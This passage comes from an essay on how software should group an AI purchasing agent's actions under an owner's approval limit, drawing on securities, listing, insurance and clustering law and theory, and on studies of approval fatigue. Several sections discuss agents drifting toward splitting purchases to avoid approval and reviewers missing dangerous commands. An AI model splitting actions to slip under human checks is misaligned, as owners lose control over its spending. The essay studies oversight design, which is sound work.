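The factors had no fixed weights. Suppose a company sold shares in March to build a factory and more shares in June to pay off a loan. The two sales match in class of securities and type of payment but not in purpose, and three months may or may not be "about the same time", so careful lawyers could disagree about whether the sales were one offering or two. Some exemptions had a safe harbor, a set of conditions that guarantees a particular legal result, which let a company avoid the question by waiting six months between offerings.

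The SEC replaced this test in November 2020 with a new version of its Rule 152. It thought that companies, especially small ones, found it too hard to predict the result of weighing the five factors, and that six months was too long for a business that needed money to wait. Under the new safe harbor, offerings more than 30 days apart generally count as separate. But if a private offering follows an advertised one, the company must be able to show that it didn't find the private investors through the advertising.

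For offerings closer together, Rule 152's general principle requires the company to show that each offering either meets the registration requirements or qualifies for an exemption. The SEC now mostly asks whether each offering complies on its own, rather than whether two offerings are really one as it did before.

That principle wouldn't work for an approval limit, because the problem with the fit-out is that each order complies on its own. It works better for the SEC because many of its conditions concern who the investors are and how the company reached them, which can be checked separately for each offering. The SEC still needed a running total where the condition is a number. One common exemption lets a company sell to no more than 35 people who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. With a 30-day gap between offerings, a company could have sold to 35 more of them every month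 or so, so the SEC applied the limit to all such offerings within 90 days.

The safe harbor would be easier to adapt. An owner could set a clear rule that purchases more than 30 days apart never count together. But an agent that bought the monitors in January, the desks in March and the chairs in May would then never have to ask for approval. Rule 152 addresses this problem by withholding its protection from any plan to evade registration. That exception depends on the company's motive, which an investigator can look into afterward but payment software can't detect.

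### Deals that need shareholders' approval

The Hong Kong stock exchange uses a list of factors in a rule that is much closer to an approval limit. A listed company needs its shareholders' approval for a major deal, generally one that amounts to 25% or more of the company on any of several measures, such as assets or revenue. Under Listing Rule 14.22, the exchange can treat a series of deals as one if the company completes them all within 12 months or if they are otherwise related.

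Rule 14.23 lists factors for making that decision. They include whether the deals:

- are with the same party, or with parties connected to one another
- involve shares or interests in one particular company or group
- involve parts of one asset
- together take the company substantially into a business that wasn't one of its main activities before

The first factor concerns the counterparty, the second and third concern the resource, and the fourth concerns the effect. The 12-month period covers time. Purpose is the only one of the five criteria that the test does not address separately, perhaps because the exchange can judge the other four from contracts and accounts.

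The fourth factor can connect deals with different parties for different assets if they add up to a change that shareholders would want to vote on. The equivalent for the small firm might be several modest purchases that together commit it to a new line of work. The owner would not learn of that commitment from the seller or budget totals, even if one of them happened to trigger a request.

### One event, one cause or related acts

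Insurers also have to decide when several losses count as one, because policies often apply limits and deductibles to each claim or event. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. If a policy has a deductible of $1,000 and the policyholder has five losses of $900, the insurer pays nothing if the losses count separately and $3,500 if they count as one.

The House of Lords decided a case like this in *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003). Sales staff had given thousands of customers poor advice about pensions, and compensation came to more than £125 million. No customer's claim was above £35,000, but the deductible was £1 million per claim. The policy combined claims that resulted from a single act or omission, or from a related series of them. The policyholders pointed to one underlying failure, their lack of proper staff training and monitoring. The Lords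 held that this wasn't enough under the wording, because each customer's loss came from the particular advice they had received.

A different clause might have changed the answer. English courts read "event" narrowly, as something that happens at a particular time and place. An "originating cause" can be much broader, including a continuing state of affairs or even a failure to do something, so poor training could qualify. In the purchasing log, the three furniture orders look like three events with one originating cause, the decision to fit out the office. But all eight calls also share a cause, the decision to let an agent handle the purchasing.

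To decide whether losses come from one event, courts consider the "unities" of time, place, cause and intention. The approach goes back to an arbitration over three airliners that hijackers blew up in 1970 at Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan. The arbitrator treated their destruction as one event. The hijackers had seized the planes separately but blew them up together, at one place and for one purpose.

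The unities don't all have to be present, and no formula combines them. In *Scott v Copenhagen Reinsurance* (2003), the English Court of Appeal considered aircraft at Kuwait's airport when Iraq invaded in 1990. Iraqi forces took the Kuwaiti planes almost at once, while a British Airways jet stayed on the ground and was destroyed months later. Both losses happened in the same place and resulted from the invasion, but the court refused to combine them. Judges in these cases ask whether an informed observer in the policyholder's position would see one event. An approval limit could use the same test, with the observer in the owner's position.

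*AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017) concerned the third kind of clause. A developer was selling holiday properties at two resorts, one in Turkey and one in Morocco. A firm of solicitors was supposed to hold investors' money until there was adequate security for it, but released it too early. When the developments failed, 214 investors claimed more than £10 million. The solicitors' policy covered £3 million per claim and combined claims arising from "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". The insurer, AIG, wanted all the claims to count as one so that it would pay at most £3 million.

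Nobody seriously doubted that the solicitors had made similar mistakes each time, so the main question was whether the transactions were "related". The first judge had required the transactions to depend on one another, and the Court of Appeal had required an "intrinsic" relationship. The UK Supreme Court rejected both tests because the clause contained neither requirement. It held that related transactions must "in some way fit together", and that deciding whether they do takes judgment on the facts.

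On that basis, the investors in Turkey belonged together because they had put money into one development and were protected by one trust over it. The same was true of the investors in Morocco. But the two groups had invested in different places under different trusts, so the Court treated them separately, even though the developer, the solicitors and the legal arrangements were the same or similar.

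The distinction between similar and related transactions is useful for the purchasing log. Desks and chairs are related because they are used together, but two orders of printer paper can be identical without being related in that way. If the firm opened a second office across town and bought the same furniture from the same shops, *Woodman* would be a reason to treat furnishing that office as a separate undertaking.

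### When software has to apply the test

Most of these tests rely on a person to weigh the factors. An approval system has to compute a value for each factor and combine those values before the next payment goes out.

A points score is the obvious way to imitate weighing. Suppose two purchases get two points for sharing a budget, one for having the same or related sellers, and one for being within 36 hours of each other. A score of three or more links them, and the software adds each new purchase to the earlier ones it is linked to. The monitors, desks and chairs are all linked to one another. The paper scores only two points with the monitors, and the plumber only two with the chairs, so neither joins the group. The agent asks before buying the desks, the chairs and the subscription, with no needless or missed escalations.

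This result is little evidence of how well the score would work elsewhere, because the weights suit a log whose right answers are already known. If the pipe had burst on Tuesday instead of Thursday, the plumber would have scored three points with the monitors and desks, and the agent would have asked about the plumber too.

Any fixed score for yes-or-no criteria is equivalent to some combination of "and" and "or", so the score isn't really a third method either. With these weights, it links two purchases if they share a budget and are also close in time or from related sellers. Unlike a fixed score, judges can consider something that isn't on the list, or give a factor less weight because of the facts of one case. AMLA leaves room for that by allowing transactions to be linked when none of its criteria apply.

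A language model could weigh the factors more as a judge does, for example by reading the order descriptions and recognizing that desks and chairs go together. But it might change its answer when someone rewords a description, much as one model in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose a different key when the label changed. Courts disagree too, as the three courts in *Woodman* did, but an appeal produces a single answer that later courts can follow. A model's judgment about one purchase doesn't bind it on the next unless the software stores that judgment.

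When a test is applied matters as much as how it is worded. The judges in *Woodman* decided what belonged together after the developments had failed and the investors had made their claims. When the agent buys the monitors, it may only have planned to buy the desks and chairs, or may not have planned to yet. The software has to make a provisional decision and revise it as more orders come in, so it needs a record of calls that seemed too small to matter. AFME raised this problem about another part of the draft, which counts three or more transactions in 12 months as a sign of an ongoing relationship. A currency exchange that didn't have to identify a customer on the first two visits may not know that the next visit is the customer's third.

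Some regulators avoid judgment by choosing criteria that software can apply. International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges* describes a separate proposal on when one EU country's financial intelligence unit should pass a report of suspicious activity to another's. The proposed criteria use structured data, so the units' existing network can apply them automatically. AMLA expects this to reduce over-sharing and under-sharing. These criteria are easier to automate than a test of whether two payments serve one project, because a form can record which country a report concerns but has no standard field for a shared project.

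An approval system could use fixed rules for the clear cases, such as twelve instalments under one contract or two orders with the same project number. In unclear cases, the agent could ask the owner how to classify the purchase before she has to approve any amount. For example, it might ask, "Are these monitors part of the office fit-out?" This still interrupts her, but if the software stores her answer, it can help classify later purchases. The agent should raise the question before it buys the monitors, while the owner can still ask what the rest of the fit-out will cost.

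Safe harbors could reduce the number of these questions. The owner might exempt up to $150 of printer paper a month from every group, which would remove the needless request about paper under "same budget or same seller". If the agent mislabeled part of a project as paper, it could hide at most $150 a month, whereas a 30-day gap between purchases sets no such limit.

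## Why no grouping rule avoids both errors

The points score in the last section sorted the purchasing log perfectly, but only because its weights were chosen to fit that log. Better rules may sort more logs correctly, but no rule that works from the software's records can sort every log correctly. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The owner wants the approval limit to apply to undertakings. She wants to hear about a project above the limit however the agent divides it, and doesn't want to hear about unrelated purchases that happen to add up to more.
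2. The software has only the recorded features of the calls to go on, such as times, sellers, amounts and labels.
3. Some divided undertakings leave the same record as some sets of unrelated steps.
4. The rule gives the same answer whenever the record is the same.

If all four are true, some records have no right answer. For example, the agents of two firms, Ash and Birch, might both leave this record:

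| When | Purchase | Seller | Amount | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00 | Projector | North | $600 | Facilities | Office equipment |
| Tue 11:00 | Table | South | $600 | Facilities | Office equipment |

The owners of Ash and Birch have each told their agent to handle the office purchases and set a limit of $1,000. Ash is setting up a meeting room, which its owner regards as one $1,200 decision. At Birch, the projector replaces a broken one in the training room and the table is for the kitchen, and the owner would happily leave both purchases to the agent.

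A rule that adds the two purchases together makes Birch's agent ask for approval needlessly before buying the table, while one that counts them separately lets the purchases for Ash's meeting room go through without approval. Giving each firm its own rule wouldn't solve the problem, because one firm could face both cases, setting up a meeting room in March and replacing a projector and a table in September.

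A rule could handle every other purchase correctly and fail only on this pair, so the argument doesn't show that mistakes are common. A designer can also avoid either error alone, by always asking or by never asking.

### If the owner only wants to cap spending

Some owners don't care which undertaking a purchase belongs to. Suppose both owners worry that someone will hijack the agent, and they want to lose no more than $1,000 before anyone checks. Both would then want the agent to ask before buying the table, whatever it was for, so it no longer matters that the records are identical. For these owners, a single budget for all spending has no gaps.

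The drawback is that ordinary work stops when the budget runs out. In the purchasing log, the agent would have to ask before every purchase after the monitors. A budget of $5,000 a month would let the work continue, but it would also let the agent buy the $2,330 fit-out without asking. That is fine for an owner who only fears theft. An owner who also wants to decide on projects needs a separate limit for them, and the same argument applies to that limit.

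Even with a plain budget, two different situations can produce the same record for a while. Suppose the budget is $1,000, a $600 order times out, and the agent then wants to spend $500. The new total would be $1,100 if the order went through and $500 if it failed, but the record shows only a timeout in both cases. Zhou and Zhang point out that releasing the money reserved for such an order could allow an extra purchase, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. The seller can usually settle this later by confirming whether it received the order, but it can't confirm whether a projector and a table were part of one project.

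### Richer records

Adding a field for the room would distinguish the two firms. Ash's record would show the same meeting room twice, and Birch's would show the training room and the kitchen. The more the software records, the fewer undertakings look like unrelated purchases. Recording more is the best practical answer to the argument, but it has limits.

If the agent fills in the new field, it can make the two records identical again by writing "office" for every room. Lineage records don't rely on what the agent reports, but they connect purchases poorly.

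Kurady and colleagues list several things that even a complete log of a workflow may not show. The log leaves out an agent's memory and any reasoning it doesn't record, so the plan that connects Ash's projector to its table may be missing as well. Mistakes in reading documents can also make a total too high, for example when the same insurance loss appears under two claim numbers.

Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe the resources a tool may use, the data it may send and the changes it may make elsewhere. But a contract that lists effects the tool can't produce may block permitted work, and one that omits real effects may let unauthorized behavior through. A contract also goes out of date if the tool starts sending data to another service without changing its name or inputs.

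Sometimes software can't record what distinguishes two cases. Ash's owner may have thought of the meeting room as one project without telling anyone, or may not have thought about it until she saw the bill. She could define a project in advance as all purchases for the same room within three months. Software could apply that definition consistently, but it might not match her own view of a particular purchase. If she furnished a room in January and replaced a broken chair there in March, she probably wouldn't call the new chair part of the same project.

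Asking her whether the projector and the table belong together would settle the case, but at Birch that question is almost as annoying as a request to approve the table.

### Random checks

A rule could make the agent ask at random, with probability *p*, in cases with a given record. The chance of a gap at Ash, where the meeting room gets through without a request, would then be 1 − *p*, and the chance of a needless escalation to Birch's owner would be *p*. The two always add up to 1, so lowering the chance of error at one firm raises it by the same amount at the other.

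The same reasoning gives a minimum error for any rule, random or not. Let *P*(*r*) be the share of divided undertakings above the limit that leave record *r*, and *Q*(*r*) the share of sets of unrelated steps that leave the same record. Then:

gap rate + needless rate ≥ Σᵣ min(*P*(*r*), *Q*(*r*))

The gap rate is the share of those undertakings that proceed without approval, and the needless rate is the share of the unrelated sets that trigger an approval request. For each record, the rule adds *P*(*r*)(1 − *p*) + *Q*(*r*)*p* to the combined error. This is a weighted average of *P*(*r*) and *Q*(*r*), so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

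Suppose that 10% of divided undertakings and 5% of unrelated sets leave the same ambiguous record, and that the software can tell all the others apart. The right-hand side is then 5%. Always asking about the ambiguous record gives a gap rate of 0% and a needless rate of 5%. Never asking gives 10% and 0%, and asking half the time gives 5% and 2.5%.

Random checks still show how often an ambiguous record involves a real project. They also make it risky for an agent to rely on splitting. If the owner checks a random 10% of ambiguous cases, an agent that splits 20 projects has about a 12% chance that none will be checked (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

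### Rare overlaps can become common

A 5% overlap hardly matters as long as the agent's choice of plan doesn't depend on the limit. In that case, the owner of a firm with one ambiguous pair of purchases a year can reasonably ignore the problem.

But an agent that works under a rule for long enough may start to favor plans that don't require approval. Approval requests take time, and sometimes the owner says no. If a developer trains an agent to finish tasks quickly, or the agent keeps notes on which plans went smoothly, plans that avoid requests will become more common, even if the agent doesn't know that a limit exists.

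In the example, suppose the share of divided undertakings that leave the ambiguous record rises from 10% to 60%. If the rule never makes the agent ask about that record, the gap rate also rises from 10% to 60%. If the rule always makes the agent ask, there are still no gaps, and the needless rate stays at 5% because the unrelated purchases haven't changed. A low gap rate measured before the agent adapted is therefore weak evidence about the rate afterward.

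There is more evidence of people splitting actions to avoid oversight than of AI agents doing so. The bank customers, for example, split cash deposits to avoid reports. The customer-support agent that issued partial refunds within its $500 limit did something similar, but nothing in that test shows that it was trying to avoid human approval.

Past logs may also understate the problem. Zhou and Zhang note that excessive access can go unused in a normal run, and the timeouts that expose failures may never occur. They propose test environments that introduce such failures and compare different plans for the same task. The tests would count the violations that get through and the permitted plans that are wrongly rejected. For an approval limit, these would correspond to gaps and needless escalations.

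### Chains of links

Grouping purchases is also difficult even when the software records everything correctly, because links don't carry over from one pair of purchases to the next, as the box of pens in the last section showed. The printer paper shares a seller with the monitors, and the monitors share a budget with the desks, but the paper and the desks share neither.

A rule that puts each call in exactly one group has to merge such chains or cut them. If "same seller or same budget" merges chains, the monitors, desks, paper, chairs and plumber form a single group:

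$880 + $760 + $140 + $690 + $300 = $2,770

Only $2,330 of this is the fit-out.

Cutting the chain means ignoring a link. *Simple Algorithms for Bad Triangle Transversals with Applications to Correlation Clustering* (Adriaens and Tatti, 2026) calls three items a "bad triangle" if two of the pairs belong together and the third pair doesn't. Every way of grouping the three gets at least one pair wrong. Putting the paper, monitors and desks together wrongly joins the paper to the desks. Separating only the paper breaks its link to the monitors, and separating only the desks breaks their link to the monitors. Separating all three gets two pairs wrong, and joining only the paper and the desks gets all three wrong.

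Adriaens and Tatti cite a 1967 proof by Davis that if every pair has a label and there are no bad triangles, some grouping gets every pair right. The purchasing log has three bad triangles, each made up of the paper, the monitors and one other Facilities purchase. Ignoring the link between the paper and the monitors removes all three. But the resulting grouping, which fits the links best, still puts the plumber with the fit-out and so causes a needless escalation.

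In a log with thousands of calls, even finding the grouping with the fewest wrong pairs may be impractical. Adriaens and Tatti prove that guaranteeing a result within about 0.05% of the minimum is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The best approximate method they cite guarantees at most about 1.5 times the minimum number of wrong pairs.

Keeping a separate total for each seller and each budget stops the chain from growing, but it can miss a project that only a chain holds together. Suppose the agent makes three purchases for a new office:

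- $450 of monitors from North, charged to IT
- $100 of cables from North, charged to Facilities
- $500 of desks from South, charged to Facilities

The project costs $1,050, but the North total is $550, the Facilities total is $600, and no other total is above $500. A rule that merged chains of linked purchases would catch the project, but it would also add up a $450 printer from North charged to IT, $100 of light bulbs from North charged to Facilities, and a $500 plumber's bill charged to Facilities. These have the same amounts and pattern of links as the office purchases, but they are unrelated to one another.

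### Merged groups in real payment data

Analysts of cryptocurrency payments have seen merged chains grow quickly. One person can control many Bitcoin addresses, and a payment often sends change to another of the payer's addresses. An analyst who recognizes the change can link the two addresses and gradually work out which addresses have the same owner.

*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a model that identifies change with a false positive rate of 0.044%. Merging addresses based on the model's predictions reduced the number of groups from 184.3 million to 39.8 million, but one of the resulting groups contained 223.9 million addresses. It included 113 of the 273 services, such as exchanges and gambling sites, that the researchers had labels for. Across hundreds of millions of transactions, even a tiny error rate produces many false links, and one false link is enough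 to merge two large groups.

The researchers then also used the model's predictions to block some merges. If a payment appeared to go to someone else, the payer's group and the recipient's group had to stay apart. This prevented 413,608 merges and left only seven cases in which two labeled services were joined. The number of such cases rose to 12 at a false positive rate of 0.1% and to 60 at 1%. The researchers accepted that the rule might also block some correct merges.

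Combining linking rules also greatly reduces the number of groups. In *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025), a study of another cryptocurrency, one rule produced about 19.2 million groups and another about 18.5 million. Using both produced 8.8 million. Many of the additional merges may be correct, but according to the study, false links probably caused its unusually large groups.

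These analysts had an advantage over someone designing an approval limit. If address A has the same owner as address B, and B has the same owner as C, then A and C have the same owner, so a chain leads to a wrong group only when one of its links is false. In the purchasing log, the chain leads to a wrong group even though every link is true, including the one between the paper and the monitors, which came from the same seller.

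A firm's log is also far smaller than a blockchain, so its groups will grow more slowly. The owner could still use the same remedy by telling the software that printer paper never belongs to a project. That would stop it from merging the paper with the monitors, however many features they shared.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can meet three reasonable-sounding conditions at once. In his theorem, a method starts with a distance between every pair of items, with similar items closer together, and puts each item in exactly one group. For purchases, the distance could be the time between them or a score based on several features.

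Kleinberg's conditions are:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups. If the distances are times, stretching a week's purchases over a year in the same proportions leaves the groups as they were.
- **Richness.** Every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances. However the owner might divide her purchases into projects, some pattern of purchases would lead the method to that division.
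- **Consistency.** Moving items in the same group closer together, and items in different groups further apart, doesn't change the groups. If the agent bought the parts of the fit-out closer together and everything else further away, the fit-out would still be one group.

Three purchases are enough to show the conflict. Richness requires that some distances between them, say 2, 3 and 4, make the method put all three in one group, and that others, say 5, 7 and 9, make it keep all three separate.

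Consistency allows the distances inside a group to shrink, so the method must still give the single group when all three distances are 2. It also allows the distances between groups to grow, so the method must still keep the separate purchases apart when all three distances are 9. But multiplying 2, 2 and 2 by 4.5 gives 9, 9 and 9, so scale invariance requires the same answer in both cases, which contradicts the two different answers that consistency requires.

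Kleinberg proved the more general result that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never produce both a grouping and a finer version of that grouping. Such a method couldn't treat the fit-out as one project in one log and split it into computers and furniture in another while grouping everything else the same way.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, a method that starts with every item separate and keeps joining the closest pair of groups. The result depends on when it stops:

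| When to stop joining | Condition it fails | What this would mean for purchases |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed number of groups | Richness | The software always finds, say, three projects, even if there was only one |
| At a fixed distance | Scale invariance | The software links purchases within, say, 24 hours of each other |
| At a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency | An unrelated purchase can change which others belong together |

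The rule in the last row can produce odd results. Suppose the software links two purchases if the gap between them is at most a quarter of the longest gap between any two purchases in the log. With purchases on the 1st, 4th and 11th of a month, the longest gap is ten days and the cutoff is 2.5 days, so all three are separate. If the agent makes the last purchase on the 21st instead, the longest gap is 20 days and the cutoff is five days, so the first two purchases join into one group although neither has changed.

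### How far the theorem applies to approval limits

The argument from identical records shows that every approval rule must make mistakes, and it doesn't need distances. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't prove this, because it concerns how groups may change when distances change and doesn't involve a right answer for any particular log.

An approval rule can also give up scale invariance without losing much. With only two purchases there is only one distance, so a scale-invariant rule would have to group every pair of purchases or none, whether they were an hour or a year apart, and no owner would want that. The time windows described earlier all have a fixed scale, such as 24 hours or 30 days, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. It does show that someone has to choose the scale, because a rich and consistent method can't derive it from the pattern of purchases alone.

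Approval also requires less than clustering does. The owner needs to know whether a total is above $1,000, and different groupings often give the same answer. The desks trigger a request whether or not the plumber is later added to the same group. But approval is harder in another way, because a clustering method starts with all the items, while the agent has to decide about the monitors before it has ordered the desks.

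### Ways around the theorem

Later researchers mostly blamed the consistency condition. Ackerman and Ben-David argued in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that it is too strong. If six groups move apart so that they form three close pairs, the six may be as clear as before, but three larger groups now look better. Kleinberg's condition still requires the method to return six.

"Measures of Clustering Quality: A Working Set of Axioms for Clustering" proposes scoring groupings instead of producing one. Under its version of consistency, making a grouping clearer must not worsen its score, but another grouping's score may improve by more. The paper shows that several measures meet this condition, along with scale invariance and a slightly weaker form of richness.

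One of their measures, called weakest link, takes the longest step needed to get from one item to another within a group and divides it by the shortest distance between groups. A lower score is better. With time as the distance, separating the fit-out from the paper scores about 5.3 for the first four purchases in the log. The longest step within the fit-out is the 24 hours and 40 minutes between the desks and the chairs, while the paper is only 4 hours and 40 minutes from the desks. Grouping Monday's purchases together and leaving the chairs separate scores 0.23. The wrong grouping scores much better, even though the measure meets every condition, because time is a poor guide to which purchases belong together.

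Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, kept a method that returns one grouping, but required consistency only when the best number of groups stays the same. They choose the number at which adding one more group helps the most. Single linkage then meets all of their conditions. But they exclude as trivial any result that puts all items in one group or leaves every item separate. For an approval limit, those results are often the right ones. With two purchases they are the only possible ones, so the method couldn't be used on the projector and the table.

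A third approach is to keep several levels of grouping. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, show that methods producing nested groups can meet versions of all three of Kleinberg's conditions. The desks and chairs could form a furniture group inside the fit-out, which could be inside the running of the office. If the furniture later stood out more clearly, the fit-out could remain as a larger group around it. Infinitely many methods meet these conditions, but they all include the groups that are separated clearly enough and differ only on the less clear ones.

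However, Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem applies again once one level is chosen at the end. An approval system could avoid choosing by checking the total at every level. With the same $1,000 limit at each level, this would amount to a plain budget, since the whole office's total is always at least as large as that of any project in it. The owner could set limits of $1,000 for a project and $5,000 a month for the whole office, but she would then have to say which level counts as a project. And since the software would build the same nested groups for Ash and Birch, it would still treat the meeting room and the two replacements alike.

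## Choosing a unit by the cost of each error

If every rule makes mistakes, the owner can still pick the one whose mistakes cost her least. Suppose a rule leaves *G* gaps a week at an average cost of *a* each, and causes *N* needless escalations at a cost of *b* each. Its expected weekly cost is:

cost = *aG* + *bN*

In an invented example, four undertakings a week exceed a firm's limit. Under a narrow rule, the agent asks for approval 10 times a week and raises two of the four, which leaves two gaps and eight needless escalations. Under a wide rule, it asks 80 times and raises all four, which leaves no gaps but 76 needless escalations. The wide rule therefore prevents two gaps but adds 68 needless escalations, so it is worthwhile if a gap does more than 34 times as much harm as a needless escalation.

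If a question takes two minutes of the owner's time and she values her time at $60 an hour, it costs $2, so the wide rule is cheaper only if a gap costs more than $68. A gap usually costs much less than the price of the undertaking, because she would have approved most undertakings anyway. Suppose she would refuse one in 20 office fit-outs at $2,330, and would lose half the money on those she would have refused. A gap then costs about $58 on average, so the narrow rule is slightly cheaper. If she would refuse one in ten, a gap costs about $117 and the wide rule is cheaper.

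The person who sets the limit may not be harmed by both kinds of error. In fraud detection, a missed fraud costs the bank money, while a false alarm blocks an honest customer. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) warn in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that a model tuned only to reduce missed fraud can turn away some groups of customers much more often than others. Similarly, when a refund agent asks for approval needlessly, the customer has to wait.

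### When more questions stop fewer mistakes

The formula assumes that an escalation prevents the harm, which is true only if the owner reads the request and refuses when she should. Suppose that all four undertakings in the example are bad and that she would refuse them if she read carefully. The narrow rule sends her 10 requests a week, including two of the bad undertakings, and she stops each of those with probability 0.9, or 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a week. The wide rule sends her 80 requests, including all four, but the probability falls to 0.4, so she stops only 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The wide rule therefore sends her more requests and stops fewer bad undertakings, so no choice of *a* and *b* would justify it.

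In general, if a rule raises *r* bad undertakings among *n* requests, and the reviewer stops each with probability *s*(*n*), then:

bad undertakings stopped = *r* × *s*(*n*)

The wide rule doubles *r*, so it comes out ahead only if *s* falls by less than half, to no lower than 0.45.

The best evidence on how *s* changes comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

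If those rates held elsewhere, and a rule moved the typical bad request from early in a session to after the fiftieth prompt, the agent would have to ask about 3.4 times as many bad actions for people to stop the same number. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner spending her own money. Testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw few. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that people stop paying attention to constant requests, but pointed out that the check still missed 11%.

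Reviewers may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The changes didn't get smaller, and the approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. However, Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

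Some people respond to frequent requests by turning them off, which reduces *s* to zero. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

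### Fewer questions are not always enough

One study found that people who received fewer approval requests were less careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

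| How the system decided what to ask | Average number of requests | Share of overreaching requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model cleared some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Participants first set a rule for each kind of action | 10.9 | 66.8% |

In the second group, seven of the ten requests were for actions beyond the task, yet people approved nearly half of those. Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The third group's figure is harder to compare because participants who set a "never" rule didn't see the requests that rule blocked. But the study doesn't support the idea that a designer can make people careful just by asking less often.

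The rules in the third group were "allow", "ask" and "never", with no amounts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. Someone who wanted to be asked about large purchases but not about a $12 insurance policy could not set that rule. An approval limit would make this possible, but it needs a unit.

### One approval for a plan with a cap

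No analyst could carefully approve each of the hundreds of calls that South's advertising agent makes. South recommends setting the budget and approved targets in advance and having the advertising system enforce them. The analyst then makes one decision about the whole job.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These figures aren't fully comparable, since a user may reject a plan just to get a better one. But plans also give the user more information. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the reviewer the least information.

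South describes a way to record such an approval for payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs an "intent mandate" containing the instruction, and approving a specific purchase produces a "cart mandate". For purchases the user has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, but only if the purchase meets the conditions exactly. The owner in the purchasing log could record her $2,500 allowance for the fit-out this way and add a deadline.

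Refusals also need a defined unit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the owner says no to the $760 desks, the owner should be able to say whether the agent should look for cheaper desks or stop fitting out the office.

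An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out an approved plan, so the owner may want to check its progress. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to check so that the task takes the least total time. A check takes time even if everything is fine, but if the agent continues after a mistake, the user has to find the mistake and the agent has to redo every step since. The steps' chances of success multiply, so two steps that are each 70% likely to be right have a 49% chance of both being right.

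In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model assumes that a check always reveals whether something is wrong, however many checks came before, so it leaves out the decline in *s*. It also assumes that the agent can redo the work, which it can't after a nonrefundable purchase.

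### Notices and later review

A notice tells the owner what the agent is doing without making it wait. It takes less time than an approval request, but the owner can ignore it, and it prevents harm only if she can still intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions at first and in more than 40% as they gained experience, while their interruption rate rose from about 5% to 9%. This suggests that some people move from approving steps to watching for problems.

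Watching an agent is easier if people know when to look. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check on an agent, even though they could take control of it. A notice such as "I will order the chairs at 3 p.m. unless you object" would give the owner a specific time to look, but her silence could just mean she hadn't seen the notice.

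The owner can leave reversible actions for later review, as Tallam's distinction suggests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends also considering how much damage an action could do. The automated check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* skips edits to files inside the user's project because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.

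A right of return reduces the cost of a gap from the price of the goods to the cost of sending them back. If returning the $880 monitors would cost $40, the owner has much less reason to stop the agent before it buys them. But people can put reviews off. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers checked finished work, and their median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, so later review doesn't prevent people from becoming less careful.

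### A different unit for each kind of harm

The same unit rarely suits spending, messages, deletions and private data. Spending adds up by project, but the harm from deleting customer records depends on how many the agent deletes, whichever project they belong to. The charity director's two possible worries about email would also need different ways of counting.

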